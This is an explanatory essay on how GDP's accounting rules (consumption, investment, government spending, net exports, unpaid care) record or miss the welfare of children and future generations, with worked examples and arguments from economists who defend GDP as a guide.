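# Why GDP is a poor guide to the long-run welfare of future generations

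## What GDP measures and what the welfare of future generations means

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Statisticians value most items at their market price, and items without a price, such as state schooling, at what they cost to provide. The rules come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), a United Nations standard first published in 1953. GDP is still the number that governments watch most closely, according to *Beyond GDP*, a commentary from the Center for Global Development.

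Politicians and the media also use GDP as shorthand for progress in general, as the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP observed in *Counting What Counts* (2026). People then take GDP growth as evidence that today's children and later generations will live well. Economists, statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether growth is evidence of this. In May 2026, the United Nations opened talks among its member states on how to measure progress beyond the traditional economic figures (United Nations, 2026).

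### How the sum works

"Final" means that statisticians count a product once, when it reaches its last buyer. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $2, the miller sells flour to a baker for $3, and the baker sells bread for $5. GDP rises by $5, because the price of the bread already includes the value of the wheat and the flour.

Everything that a country makes or imports has to go somewhere. Firms use some of it up in making other things, households and governments consume some, firms and governments install some as new capital, and the rest goes abroad. Set total supply equal to total use, subtract what firms use up, move imports to the other side, and the result is the identity found in every economics textbook:

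GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

| Part | What it covers | Invented economy, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| C, consumption | What households buy, from food to haircuts | 62 |
| I, investment | New buildings, machines and software, and changes in firms' inventories | 20 |
| G, government spending | Public services such as schools, courts and defence | 19 |
| X, exports | What foreigners buy from the country | 30 |
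| M, imports | What the country buys from foreigners | 31 |
| GDP | 62 + 20 + 19 + (30 − 31) | 100 |

Oulton's *GDP and the System of National Accounts* (2018) puts consumption at 60 to 65 percent of GDP, investment at about 20 percent, and net exports at 1 to 3 percent, positive or negative. Imports are subtracted because consumption, investment and government spending already include them. A household that orders a $500 phone from abroad adds $500 to both consumption and imports, so GDP doesn't change.

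### Real and nominal, total and per person, gross and net, flow and stock

Nominal GDP is the sum in the prices of the day, so it can rise because a country makes more or because everything costs more. Real GDP is the same sum adjusted for price changes. The first official American estimates, which the economist Simon Kuznets prepared in the early 1930s, show how much the two can differ. In the summary bulletin *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) reported that the income the country produced fell from $83.0 billion in 1929 to $39.4 billion in 1932, a drop of 53 percent. But wholesale prices had fallen by 32 percent. Dividing the income index (47.4) by the price index (0.68) puts real income at about 70 percent of its 1929 level. Kuznets suspected that wholesale prices had dropped further than prices in general, so he put the real fall at 30 to 40 percent.

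Total GDP also grows when the population does. If output rises by 2 percent and the population by 3 percent, output per person falls by about 1 percent, and the per-person figure is more relevant to most questions about how people live. Small growth rates produce large changes over generations. At 1 percent a year, by Oulton's arithmetic, an income of $135 becomes about $1,000 in two centuries. But GDP per person measures average output, and households don't receive all of it as income. In the brief *Beyond GDP*, Johnston (2024), a former UN statistician, argues that household income and consumption, which are also in the national accounts, correspond more closely to the economic side of household welfare.

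GDP is gross, meaning that statisticians do not subtract the wear on buildings and machines. If $15 billion of the $20 billion of investment in the invented economy only replaces what wore out during the year, net domestic product (NDP) is $85 billion, and the country has added just $5 billion to its capital. *GDP in the Future* (Kroese 2024), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, puts NDP at 10 to 20 percent below GDP in the average country, and at more than 30 percent below in some that depend on mining. The 2025 revision of the SNA also subtracts the depletion of natural resources.

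GDP is a flow, an amount per year, but later generations inherit stocks, the amounts that exist at a given moment, such as houses, machines, forests, and people's skills and health. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, former heads of government of Iceland and Scotland, point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (2026) that GDP rises when loggers fell a forest but not when the forest stays standing. The national accounts do include stocks, in balance sheets linked through other accounts to each year's income and saving, but these get much less attention than GDP. They also cover only some kinds of wealth. In the World Bank's wider estimate, which Kroese cites, human capital (people's education and health) makes up 64 percent of the world's wealth, physical capital 31 percent, and natural capital the rest.

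### Why governments began to measure national income

The United States entered the Great Depression without reliable figures for the size of its economy. Only about twenty countries had by then tried to measure their national income, according to *To GDP and beyond*, a history of the statistic. In 1932 a Senate resolution from Robert La Follette directed the Commerce Department to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. La Follette thought more federal spending would help end the slump and wanted to know where to put it. Officials also remembered how a lack of data had hampered planning in the First World War, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020).

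The U.S. Department of Commerce's report *National Income, 1929-32* went to the Senate on January 4, 1934. Kuznets planned and supervised the work while on loan from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, and the department credited him with the text in the acknowledgments. In a first-chapter section on the uses and abuses of national income figures, he wrote that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above" (p. 7 of the Senate printing).

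The last three words matter because Kuznets had just spent several pages on what the definition left out. It omitted the work of housewives, which he thought must be "imposing indeed" across 30 million families, because that work belonged to family life and could not be reliably valued. Market prices also depended on who had money, so personal services to the rich would fetch more in a country with a rich upper class than the same services elsewhere. Judging welfare also required knowing how income was distributed among persons, and no income figure covered what Kuznets called the "intensity and unpleasantness" of the effort that went into earning it.

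Yet on the page before the warning, Kuznets wrote that income paid out, per head and adjusted for the value of money, was "illuminating of movements in the nation's economic welfare." He thought the figure was informative about welfare, but objected to people who read a 30 percent fall in income as a 30 percent fall in welfare. His objections in this passage all concern the people alive at the time, not future generations.

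The Second World War then changed the measure. Kuznets's national income was a net figure, which subtracted wear and tear, and in a 1937 passage quoted in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, he wanted estimates that would also subtract armaments and other "dis-service". According to Oulton, war planners mainly wanted to know how much the armed forces could spend before household consumption fell to an unacceptable level, so they needed a measure of total output that included government spending. American statisticians made the change in 1941, under the influence of John Maynard Keynes, and the next year Milton Gilbert of the Commerce Department published the identity in its modern form. In 1944 and 1945 Kuznets argued against including government spending, but he lost. The resulting measure was gross national product (GNP), which is similar to GDP but counts the output of a country's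 residents wherever they earn their income.

After the war, raising GNP became a goal. The body that distributed Marshall Plan aid used GNP as its benchmark, and the UN encouraged developing countries to aim for growth of at least 5 percent a year in the 1960s. Slump, war and reconstruction each last a few years, and none required a measure of how people would live two or three generations later. This history does not show that GDP is a bad guide to the distant future, since a measure built for one purpose can serve another, but it is a reason to check.

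### What the welfare of future generations can mean

To judge whether GDP is a good guide to the welfare of future generations, we first have to define that welfare, which can mean at least three things. Let *u* be the average well-being of a generation and *N* the number of people in it. Today's adults are generation 0, today's children are generation 1, and so on.

The narrowest meaning of "the welfare of future generations" is the well-being of today's children once they are adults, *u*₁. These people already exist, and researchers can observe how their lives go, with a delay of a few decades.

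A second meaning is that well-being never falls from one generation to the next, so *u*₁ is at least as high as *u*₀, *u*₂ is at least as high as *u*₁, and so on. Economists call such a path sustainable. A path on which well-being rises from 10 to 14 and then settles at 13 fails this condition, even though every later generation is better off than today's. The condition does allow a country to stay equally poor forever.

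The widest meaning is the sum of well-being over everyone who will ever live, *N*₁*u*₁ + *N*₂*u*₂ + *N*₃*u*₃ and so on. The number of people matters as well as how well they live, and so does the chance that the series ends early. Some economists also give less weight to the later terms, which is called discounting.

Three invented paths show that the choice of meaning changes the answer. The total covers the three later generations only.

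| Path | Today's adults | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren | People in each later generation | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 million | 300 million |
| Boom and decline | 10 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 10 million | 280 million |
| Larger population | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 million | 324 million |

A government that cares about today's children should choose the boom. One that wants well-being never to fall has to choose the steady path. One that wants the largest total well-being should choose the larger population, although each person in it lives a little less well than on the steady path.

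Unlike the other two meanings, the total also depends on a zero point, the level of well-being at which one more life makes the total neither larger nor smaller. In the table it is 0. If it were 8, so that only well-being above 8 added to the total, the steady path would total 60 million, the boom 40 million and the larger population 36 million. The larger population would then be the worst path instead of the best. Statistical offices cannot settle where the zero point lies, because that is a question for moral philosophy.

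What belongs in *u* is also an open question. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP covers current well-being under eight headings, including health, education, security, and how people rate their own lives. For future well-being, it instead looks at the stocks of produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital that later people will have to draw on. This approach fits the second meaning best, because capital stocks give some indication of whether present levels of well-being can last, but much less of how many people will be alive to enjoy them.

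### Three tests for a proxy

A proxy is a figure that stands in for something harder to observe. Nobody can observe how people will live in 2080, so every guide to their welfare is a proxy, and it is fair to ask the same three questions about GDP and each alternative.

- Does it line up with how well people live now?
- Does it predict how well later generations live?
- When a policy raises it, are later generations better off?

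A projection of a country's GDP in 2060 is informative about life there in 2060 only if GDP and the quality of life still go together then. The best evidence on that is whether they go together today, which researchers can examine by comparing countries, or the same country in different years.

Testing whether a measure predicts the welfare of future generations requires records long enough to compare its value in one generation with the living standards of the next. A measure can track present welfare well and still predict future welfare poorly. For example, a country that borrows heavily abroad to pay for imported food and medicine may live well for a decade, with good health and consumption figures throughout, but leave the debt to its children.

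The question about policy is the hardest to answer, and it matters most to governments because they use GDP to choose between actions. A measure can predict well and still be a bad target. Parents' income, for instance, may predict their children's health as adults largely because educated parents tend both to earn more and to look after health better. A father who doubles the family's income by taking a second job, and is never home, raises income without changing the education that explained the link. Similarly, a country might extract its oil faster, which raises this year's GDP but leaves less in the ground. Evidence has to come from cases in which a policy or an accident changed GDP and researchers could follow the next generation. No such cases exist for more distant generations, so the argument there has to rely on theory.

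The competing positions differ over which of these questions GDP answers poorly, and how poorly. Its defenders hold that real GDP per person is a good enough guide, because people in richer countries tend to live better in most respects and because, as Oulton notes, GDP already includes the investment goods on which future consumption depends. Kroese and others who start from income and wealth would keep GDP but add net domestic product and a full account of a country's assets, so that running down capital is not mistaken for prosperity. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, like the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, want governments to measure people's lives directly, including their health, security and trust in institutions. Those who take the widest view of the future argue that any such measure will mislead unless it also allows for how many people are still to come, how much weight their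 well-being should get, and the chance that a catastrophe prevents them from living.

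## How consumption, investment, government spending and net exports record children and the future

*Alternatives to Gross National Product* (England, 1997) quotes Kuznets writing in 1941 that a national income figure matters only if it helps to judge what economic activity does for a country's people, "present and future." Statisticians sort GDP by who buys the output and what kind of product it is, not by who benefits or for how long. What GDP shows about children therefore depends on the rules for recording each kind of spending.

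The rules below come from the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), which the UN Economic and Social Council adopted as the international standard in its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The 2025 SNA keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition.

### Consumption

Consumption makes up $62 billion of the invented economy's $100 billion GDP. Statisticians break it down by product, such as food, clothing and housing, but do not record which member of a household uses what. If parents spend $50 less on their son's shoes and $50 more on wine, consumption and GDP stay the same. Statisticians can use surveys to compare families with childless households, but not to measure how consumption is divided between parents and children within a family.

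Household consumption also combines things that people use up at once with things that last. A car or a washing machine counts in full in the year a household buys it, although they may use it for a decade. New homes are the main exception, because statisticians count them as investment.

The school fees parents pay count in C, while the cost of state schools counts in G. If two otherwise identical countries each spend $5 billion on schools, one through fees and the other through taxes, the first will report $5 billion more household consumption, though its children receive the same schooling. The SNA therefore has a second measure, actual final consumption, which includes both what households buy for themselves and the schooling and health care that governments and charities provide. The United Nations' *Measuring well-being*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, recommends actual final consumption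 for comparing countries, but the measure still does not separate children from adults.

National Transfer Accounts estimate how much people of each age consume, earn, give and receive. The economists Ronald Lee and Andrew Mason led their development, and research teams in dozens of countries have built them. The researchers start from the official totals, so the amounts for all ages add up to total consumption in the national accounts. They assign public schooling to pupils based on enrolment and cost per pupil, and health care based on how much each age group uses. They usually divide the rest of a household's spending by a fixed rule, in which a child up to age four counts as 0.4 of an adult and the weight rises linearly to 1 at age twenty.

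Suppose a couple with children aged four and twelve spends $31,000 on everything except schooling and health. Each adult has a weight of 1, the younger child 0.4 and the older child 0.7. Dividing the spending by the total weight of 3.1 gives an estimate of $10,000 for each adult, $4,000 for the younger child and $7,000 for the older. Adding up such estimates can show, for instance, that consumption per child is falling in a country where total consumption is growing, because most of the growth goes to health care for the old.

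This is only a partial remedy. The accounts divide household spending by an assumed rule, so they can't show which families spend unusually little on their children. They also measure what adults spend on children, not how much the children benefit, and a cheap thing can help a child more than an expensive one.

### Spending that only repairs harm

Defensive spending is economists' term for consumption that makes up for damage instead of making people better off than before. The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, another draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, gives the example of a severe winter that coincides with an influenza epidemic. Households buy more heating and medicine, so GDP rises, yet most people feel worse off than the year before. The chapter adds that people are still better off with the extra heating and medicine than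 they would be without them. The rise in GDP therefore reflects useful spending, but not an improvement on the year before.

Pollution can raise GDP in the same way. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Background and limits to GDP* gives the example of masks that people buy because the air has become worse. If a factory's fumes give children asthma, GDP includes both the factory's output and the inhalers. The damage to the children's lungs lowers GDP only later, if they miss school and earn less as adults.

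According to England, the economist Christian Leipert tried to measure West Germany's spending on damage that industrial growth had caused in six areas: the environment, transport, housing, personal security, health and the workplace. The total came to more than 10 percent of GNP, and Leipert thought even that was "only the tip of the iceberg."

The size of the figure depends on the definition used. Kuznets reluctantly accepted that commuting costs and work clothes were probably costs of production. Another economist, Juster, went much further and would have left out all spending that merely keeps people going, including food and clothing. Kuznets opposed that definition, under which almost nothing that parents buy for a small child would count. Leipert's definition is narrower, but it still requires someone to decide which hospital treatments industrial society made necessary.

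High defensive spending also doesn't mean that GDP growth is misleading. Suppose GDP rises from 100 to 120 while defensive spending rises from 10 to 12. The rest of GDP then rises from 90 to 108, also an increase of 20 percent. If defensive spending rises to 18 instead, the rest rises from 90 to 102, an increase of only 13 percent. To judge growth, we need to know whether the defensive share is rising, which Leipert's estimate of the level at one time can't show.

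### Unpaid care

A parent who looks after a child at home adds nothing to GDP. GDP includes the ingredients for the child's dinner and the petrol for the drive to school, but not the parent's cooking or driving. Paid childcare does count. If two neighbours, each at home with a toddler, instead looked after each other's child and each paid the other $20,000 a year, GDP would rise by $40,000, though both toddlers would get the same amount of care as before.

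The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), a set of drafts that a British advisory committee examined, describes unpaid household services as an important contribution to welfare but gives three reasons for leaving them out of GDP.

The System of National Accounts (SNA) leaves out unpaid household services, such as parents' care of their children, for three reasons. First, they have little connection with the rest of the economy. A farming family can decide after the harvest whether to eat, store or sell its wheat, so the SNA counts all of it, but no one can store or sell a bedtime story once a parent has read it. Second, most household services have no market price, so any value would be an estimate that is hard to add to actual payments. Third, these services neither affect economic policy nor respond to it, because a change in them does not alter tax revenue or the exchange rate.

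Another reason for excluding unpaid care is its effect on employment statistics. Labour statisticians treat people as economically active if they do work that the SNA counts as production. If unpaid care counted, almost every adult would be classed as self-employed, and United Nations drafters note that unemployment would be virtually impossible by definition.

These are good reasons for a measure meant to track markets, tax revenue and unemployment, but the claim about policy is weak. Governments subsidise nurseries partly because they expect more parents to take jobs, and the draft chapter on well-being itself mentions that rising employment increases the demand for child care. None of the reasons implies that the work is worth little to children. Richard Stone, who led the design of the SNA, said in a Nobel lecture that ignoring unpaid household activities was "not a matter of principle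 but of practical convenience" (quoted in Gaukroger, 2023, *A critical assessment of GDP as a measure of economic performance*).

Statisticians can estimate the value of unpaid child care in two ways. The input approach multiplies hours from time-use surveys by a wage. If a mother spends 30 hours a week looking after two children, and a child minder earns $15 an hour, her care is worth $450 a week, plus the cost of things like toys and heating. The output approach starts from the market price of the service. If a nursery charges $10 an hour per child, the same 30 hours are worth $600. The estimate also depends on which hours count. A father who cooks while his daughter plays on the kitchen floor is supervising her, and statisticians can count that hour as child care, as cooking, or as both.

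Bridgman and colleagues (2018), cited by the Nordic Council of Ministers, estimated that unpaid work was worth 35 percent of GDP on average in 30 countries, many of them in Europe. In the invented economy that would be $35 billion, more than investment or government spending. The share is similar in the United States, where, according to England, the household sector accounts for more than one third of GNP once Robert Eisner's estimates of home production are included. Both figures cover all kinds of housework, not only child care, and Eisner's also includes the services of household goods such as refrigerators.

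Leaving out unpaid care affects the growth of GDP as well as its level. When a mother takes a job that pays $40,000 and spends $15,000 on a nursery, GDP rises by $55,000 if the nursery hires extra staff. Nothing is subtracted for the care she used to give, because GDP never included it. Her child may be better or worse off, depending on the nursery and on what the family does with the money, but GDP doesn't show which.

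The 2025 SNA encourages countries to compile separate accounts of unpaid household work but still excludes this work from GDP. Moving it into the main accounts would also reclassify household purchases. According to the SNA's drafters, a family's food would become an input rather than consumption, like a baker's flour, and its refrigerator would become investment.

### Investment

Investment is the part of GDP that most obviously concerns the future. Statisticians count a purchase as fixed investment if the item was itself produced and will be used in production repeatedly for more than a year. The United Nations' *Capital account* lists databases and artistic originals as well as buildings, machines and software, and research and development also counts. Coal does not count, even if it is stored for years, because it can be burned only once.

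Teaching a child to read fits the idea of investment well because it costs money now and brings benefits for decades. In drafts reproduced by the UK Statistics Authority, the statisticians observe that education and medical care can change people permanently and benefit them for many years, yet schooling and health care count as consumption.

The SNA distinguishes education services from learning. A teacher produces lessons, which the pupil consumes, and the pupil then learns by studying and practising. The SNA counts an activity as production only if one person could do it for another, and no one can learn for someone else. Since learning isn't production, the knowledge it leads to is not a produced asset like a machine. The SNA acknowledges that knowledge and skills are "clearly assets in a broad sense of the term" and that not all users find the rule satisfactory.

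The argument is consistent, but it concerns the definition of production and doesn't show that the benefits of schooling are short-lived. It also leads to odd results. Building a classroom counts as investment, but teaching in it counts as consumption. If a firm pays for a staff course, the cost is an intermediate input, like electricity, and does not count as a final product. If the staff pay for the same course themselves, it counts as consumption.

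Counting schooling and children's health care as investment would not necessarily change GDP, but it would change how much the country appears to set aside for later. Suppose that $10 billion of the $19 billion of government spending in the invented economy goes on these services. Counting it as investment would raise investment from $20 billion to $30 billion and lower government spending to $9 billion, and GDP would still be $100 billion. At present, a government that cuts $1 billion from teaching to build a $1 billion motorway appears to be investing more.

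How much investment the official figure leaves out depends on how broadly investment is defined. Eisner added the assets that governments and households buy, and intangible ones such as new technology and literacy. England reports that the official figure for American private investment in 1981 was only 26 percent of this wider total. Part of the gap has since closed because official accounts now count software and research as investment, but they still leave out skills.

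Children's skills eventually show up in GDP as the wages they earn as adults, but nothing in the accounts connects those wages with their schooling. Statisticians can value the stock of human capital separately, either from people's expected earnings or from what it cost to educate them. *Measuring the Economic Flows of UK Human Capital* (Mubarak, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to sort yearly changes in this stock into standard accounting categories such as capital formation.

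Investment can also overstate what children will inherit. If a flood destroys a school, the loss appears in a separate account for asset changes unrelated to production, so it does not reduce GDP or net domestic product. The full cost of replacing the school then counts as investment. Routine upkeep counts as an input instead, so a firm that services its boiler every year records no investment, while a firm that neglects its boiler and has to buy a new one does.

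### Government spending

Statisticians value most state schools and many clinics at cost, which consists of the pay of teachers and nurses, the materials they use, and the wear on buildings and equipment. The government spending counted in GDP excludes cash that the state gives to families. Gaukroger notes that benefits and pensions are transfers, so a child allowance enters GDP only when the parents spend it, and then as consumption.

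Valuing schools at cost is a reasonable way to measure what the country spends on them. But to calculate real GDP, statisticians also need to know how the quantity of schooling changes from year to year, which is harder to measure. Until recently, Oulton writes, most countries measured the real output of government by its real input, essentially hours worked adjusted for the mix of staff. Under this method, if teachers find a better way to teach reading while their hours and pay stay the same, measured output doesn't change. Replacing a junior teacher with a senior one raises measured output even if the pupils learn no more.

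Some countries measure the output of schools by counting pupils, weighting each stage of schooling by its cost per pupil. Suppose a country has 1,000 primary pupils at $5,000 each and 800 secondary pupils at $8,000 each, for a total of $11.4 million. If it has 900 of each the next year, the total at the old costs is $11.7 million, so the measured output of schools has risen by 2.6 percent. Oulton considers this better than counting hours, but points out that it hardly accounts for quality.

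To allow for quality, statisticians have to multiply the number of pupils by some indicator of how much they learn. Britain's Office for National Statistics does this in its separate estimates of public service productivity, where it adjusts the output of schools for exam results, among other things, and the output of health care for measures such as survival rates. The choice of method can decide whether a change in a school system registers at all:

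| Change in a school system | Counting teachers' hours | Counting pupils, weighted by cost | Counting pupils, adjusted for exam results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching, same pay and pupils | No change | No change | Rises |
| 10 percent more teachers, same pupils | Rises | No change | Rises only if results improve |
| 10 percent more pupils, same teachers | No change | Rises 10 percent | Rises 10 percent, less any fall in results |

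Exam results are an imperfect guide, because they can improve when exams get easier or when parents pay for tutors. But without some adjustment of this kind, smaller classes add nothing to measured output under the pupil method, and better lessons add nothing under either of the first two methods.

Health care has the same problem. Oulton notes that statins and aspirin have greatly reduced heart attacks and strokes, sometimes at low cost, and that health price indices do not reflect this. Cost-based figures are more misleading when the improvement is cheaper. A $10 vaccine that saves a child from a $2,000 stay in a public hospital lowers the cost of government services by $1,990, although the child is better off.

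G also combines spending on schools with spending on services that many economists would rather treat as costs. Eisner argued that much of what governments spend on roads, police, courts and the military is an input to the rest of the economy and should be left out of GDP. If a government moved money from schools to prisons, G would stay the same.

Countries record public investment differently, which makes I hard to compare between them. Under international accounting standards, which France uses, a new state school counts as part of I, along with private investment. The United States counts it in G, together with the teachers' pay, and its headline investment figure covers only private investment. GDP is the same either way, but a reader who takes I as the amount set aside for the future will miss American investment in public schools and roads.

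### Net exports

Net exports are connected to what one generation leaves its children. In the invented economy, households and the government consume $81 billion of the $100 billion the country produces, which leaves $19 billion of saving. Investment is $20 billion. The $1 billion gap equals the trade deficit, and the country has to cover it by borrowing abroad or selling assets to foreigners. (This leaves aside interest, dividends and gifts that cross borders.) A country with a trade surplus adds to its claims on the rest of the world.

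A trade deficit can be good or bad for children, and the net export figure is the same in both cases. If a government borrows $100 million abroad at 4 percent to import equipment for technical schools, the next generation owes $4 million a year in interest. It still gains on balance if better training raises its output by $8 million a year. If the government spends the loan on imported wine for adults instead, the children owe the same interest but have no extra output to cover it. If nobody pays the interest, the debt grows to about $267 million in 25 years.

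Government debt owed to foreign lenders may not show up in the next generation's GDP, because GDP includes everything the country produces, even the part that goes to those lenders. Statisticians subtract these payments only when they calculate national income from GDP. A country could therefore reach the GDP that today's government promised for 2050 while its people have less income than that GDP suggests.

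A surplus is just as ambiguous. A country may run one because it makes more than it uses and builds up foreign assets, or because it is selling something it can sell only once. Suppose $10 billion of the invented economy's $30 billion of exports is oil. Without the oil, the trade deficit would be $11 billion, other things equal. England warns that unsustainable sales of natural assets can mask a deficit in a country's external accounts. He also reports a World Resources Institute estimate that Indonesia used up forest, soil and oil worth 17.3 percent of GDP in 1984. Indonesia's GDP did not subtract that loss, but net domestic product under the 2025 SNA would.

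If the country saves the oil money, children inherit foreign bonds in place of oil. Whether most of them benefit depends on who owns the bonds. A dollar adds the same amount to the country's foreign assets whether it is in a state fund, which in some sense belongs to every child, or in the foreign account of an oil minister's family.

### Seven events worth 100 each

A few invented events show how these rules combine. Each is worth $100,000, which the table shows as 100. The figures are changes compared with a year in which the event did not happen, and they depend on the following assumptions:

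- The country follows the international rules, so public investment is in I, and all values are at current prices.
- The people who do new work would otherwise have been unemployed, and nobody's later spending is included.
- The government borrows from its own residents to pay for the teacher and the buildings, so the country as a whole owes nothing new to foreigners. It pays for the vaccines by borrowing abroad, and nurses give them in the same year without extra pay.
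- The oil costs almost nothing to extract, so it was worth 100 in the ground.
- The parent is a dentist who earned 100 from private patients. No one takes over the patients, and the family was not paying for child care.

| Event | C | I | G | X − M | GDP | What a child inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state hires a teacher | 0 | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 | Whatever the pupils learn, which no official balance sheet includes |
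| The state builds a classroom | 0 | +100 | 0 | 0 | +100 | A classroom worth 100 |
| The state imports vaccines | 0 | 0 | +100 | −100 | 0 | Protection from disease, and a foreign debt of 100 |
| The country exports oil and saves the money abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 | +100 | 100 less oil and 100 more in foreign assets |
| The country exports oil and spends the money on imported luxuries | +100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 | 100 less oil |
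| The state rebuilds a school after a flood | 0 | +100 | 0 | 0 | +100 | The same school as before the flood |
| A parent leaves paid work to look after a child | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | More of the parent's time, and less family income |

GDP rises by 100 in five cases, but a child clearly inherits more than before in only two of them, the teacher and the classroom. Saving the oil money leaves the country's wealth unchanged, and rebuilding the school only makes up for a loss. Spending the oil money on imported luxuries leaves the child with less. This is also the only case in which exports and imports cancel out, so the trade balance does not reflect the oil sale.

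The vaccines are the clearest case of a benefit that adds nothing to GDP, because the country imports them. If a domestic firm had made the same vaccines with workers who would otherwise have been idle, GDP would have risen by 100, and the children would have been equally protected without a debt to foreigners. So the difference in GDP reflects a real debt, but not the vaccines' effect on health.

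Leaving work to look after a child, as the dentist does in the last row, may do harm if the family needs the money for rent or if a good nursery would have taught the child more. GDP falls by 100 whether the child ends up better or worse off, because it counts the lost dental treatment but not the parent's care.

The results also depend on some workers being idle. In a fully employed economy, a new teacher has to leave another job, and builders working on a classroom can't build an office. GDP then barely changes, even though the country now has a classroom for its children instead of an office.

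## The case that GDP per person is a good enough guide

Defenders of GDP accept most of these complaints about the recording rules. They think it matters little that GDP leaves out a parent's care or the effect of a vaccine, as long as countries with a high GDP per person also have healthy, well-taught children. Economists have defended this position by answering the usual objections, comparing rich and poor countries, and calculating the effect of steady growth over a century.

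### Oulton's answers to four objections

In *Hooray for GDP!*, Oulton (2012) urged a commission at the London School of Economics to look for policies that would raise Britain's GDP per person in the medium and long run.

Critics call GDP a hopeless measure of welfare, and Oulton replies that statisticians designed it to measure output. He still counts the goods and services available to the average person as one component of welfare, and he treats GDP as an indicator of other components, because richer countries tend to do better on those too. Across 144 countries in 2005, household consumption per head had a correlation of 0.71 with life expectancy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlation was −0.65 with infant mortality and −0.55 with inequality, so richer countries tended to have fewer infant deaths and smaller income gaps. (He used consumption, but expected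 GDP to give a very similar picture.)

A correlation of 0.71 between consumption and life expectancy means that a straight-line relationship accounts for only half of the differences in life expectancy, since 0.71 squared is 0.50. But the relationship is not a straight line, because an extra $1,000 of consumption per person goes with a much bigger gain in life expectancy in a poor country than in a rich one.

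Critics also say that growth no longer reaches most people, especially in the United States. Oulton answers with a broad measure of household income by Edward Wolff and two colleagues, which includes the value of housework and of public services such as schooling. On this measure, adjusted for household size, median household income grew by 1.01 percent a year from 1959 to 2007, while GDP per person grew by 2.18 percent a year. Over those 48 years, median income rose 62 percent and GDP per person rose about 180 percent.

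Rising inequality explains only 0.30 points of the yearly gap of 1.17 points. Another 0.45 points arise because Wolff's team used a price index that rose faster than the one for GDP. Oulton attributes the remaining 0.42 points mostly to investment, which grew faster than consumption, and to housework, whose value grows slowly by assumption. So the typical household gained, but GDP was a poor guide to how much. Even with the GDP price index, the median household's income doubled while GDP per person nearly tripled.

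The objection about happiness starts from a pattern that the economist Richard Easterlin described. At any one time, richer people in a country say they are happier than poorer people, but average happiness does not rise as the country gets richer. Easterlin explained this by saying that, above a certain income, people care mainly about how they compare with others. Oulton notes that other economists dispute the pattern, and he offers a thought experiment. Suppose people had today's incomes but could buy only what was on sale in 1800, such as candles, woollen clothes and horse-drawn carriages. He guesses that they would work far less than people do now, and concludes that people want newer products for their own sake, not just for status. Because the thought experiment concerns what people want, someone who thinks that people misjudge what will make them happy can accept it and keep the objection.

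Oulton answers the claim that a finite planet rules out endless growth by citing models in which output can grow forever if technology improves fast enough. When the scarce resource is oil, productivity has to grow faster than oil's share of GDP multiplied by the real interest rate. If oil makes up 4 percent of GDP and the interest rate is 5 percent, productivity has to grow by more than 0.2 percent a year. The condition for pollution is harder to meet, because emissions per unit of input have to fall faster than the combined growth rate of productivity and population. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year and population by 0.5 percent, emissions per unit have to fall by more than 1.5 percent a year. The models show only that lasting growth is possible, and Oulton leaves it to climate specialists to say whether Britain can grow and still meet its emission targets.

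### Rich countries and the basics of life

Oulton's correlations cover only three outcomes, so a critic could suspect him of picking convenient ones. In *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough* (2022, revised March 2026), Pritchett and Lewis looked for measures of well-being with the weakest possible link to GDP.

Their main source is the Legatum Prosperity Index, a large collection of country statistics. They took 82 indicators of living conditions, health, education and the natural environment, which the index groups into 22 elements such as nutrition, shelter and secondary schooling. They scored each indicator from 1 for the worst country to 100 for the best. On deaths of children under five, for instance, Somalia (129.4 per 1,000 births) scores 1 and Finland (2 per 1,000) scores 100.

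Pritchett and Lewis then chose which elements to count as "basic." Picking the ones that rise with income would have made the result circular, so they ignored GDP and kept each element whose median correlation with the other 21 was at least 0.6. Fourteen passed, including nutrition, life expectancy, shelter and schooling up to secondary level. Mental health, university education and all five environmental elements failed. The index of basics is a weighted average of the fourteen.

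The rule does not completely remove the circularity, because if income is what makes these elements go together, the rule will select the ones that depend on income. But when Pritchett and Lewis kept all 82 indicators and weighted them equally, GDP per person still accounted for 79 percent of the differences between countries, compared with 81 percent when they used only the fourteen basics.

At a GDP per person of about $2,000, the average for the poorest fifth of countries, the predicted score is 32, and no country that poor or poorer scored above 42. At $27,010, the average for the next-to-richest fifth, the predicted score is 87, and the lowest score for a country at or above that income was 74. Pritchett and Lewis therefore call a high GDP per person both necessary and sufficient for the basics. They name one exception, Equatorial Guinea, where a kleptocratic government kept the oil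 money for a few. The strength of the link depends on how rich a country already is:

| Group of countries | Average GDP per person | Rise in the basics that goes with a 10 percent higher GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | about $2,000 | 2.9 percent |
| Second fifth | $6,450 | 4.6 percent |
| Third fifth | $13,240 | 4.3 percent |
| Fourth fifth | $27,010 | 2.0 percent |

Pritchett and Lewis then tested the result on 100,000 indices, each combining one randomly chosen indicator from each of seven areas of life, including the environment. With equal weights, GDP per person accounted for at least 62.5 percent of the differences between countries in every index. With random weights, the lowest figure was 33 percent, in an index that gave three quarters of the weight to air pollution and child wasting (children dangerously thin for their height) and less than 1 percent to adult deaths.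 They call such weights wildly implausible.

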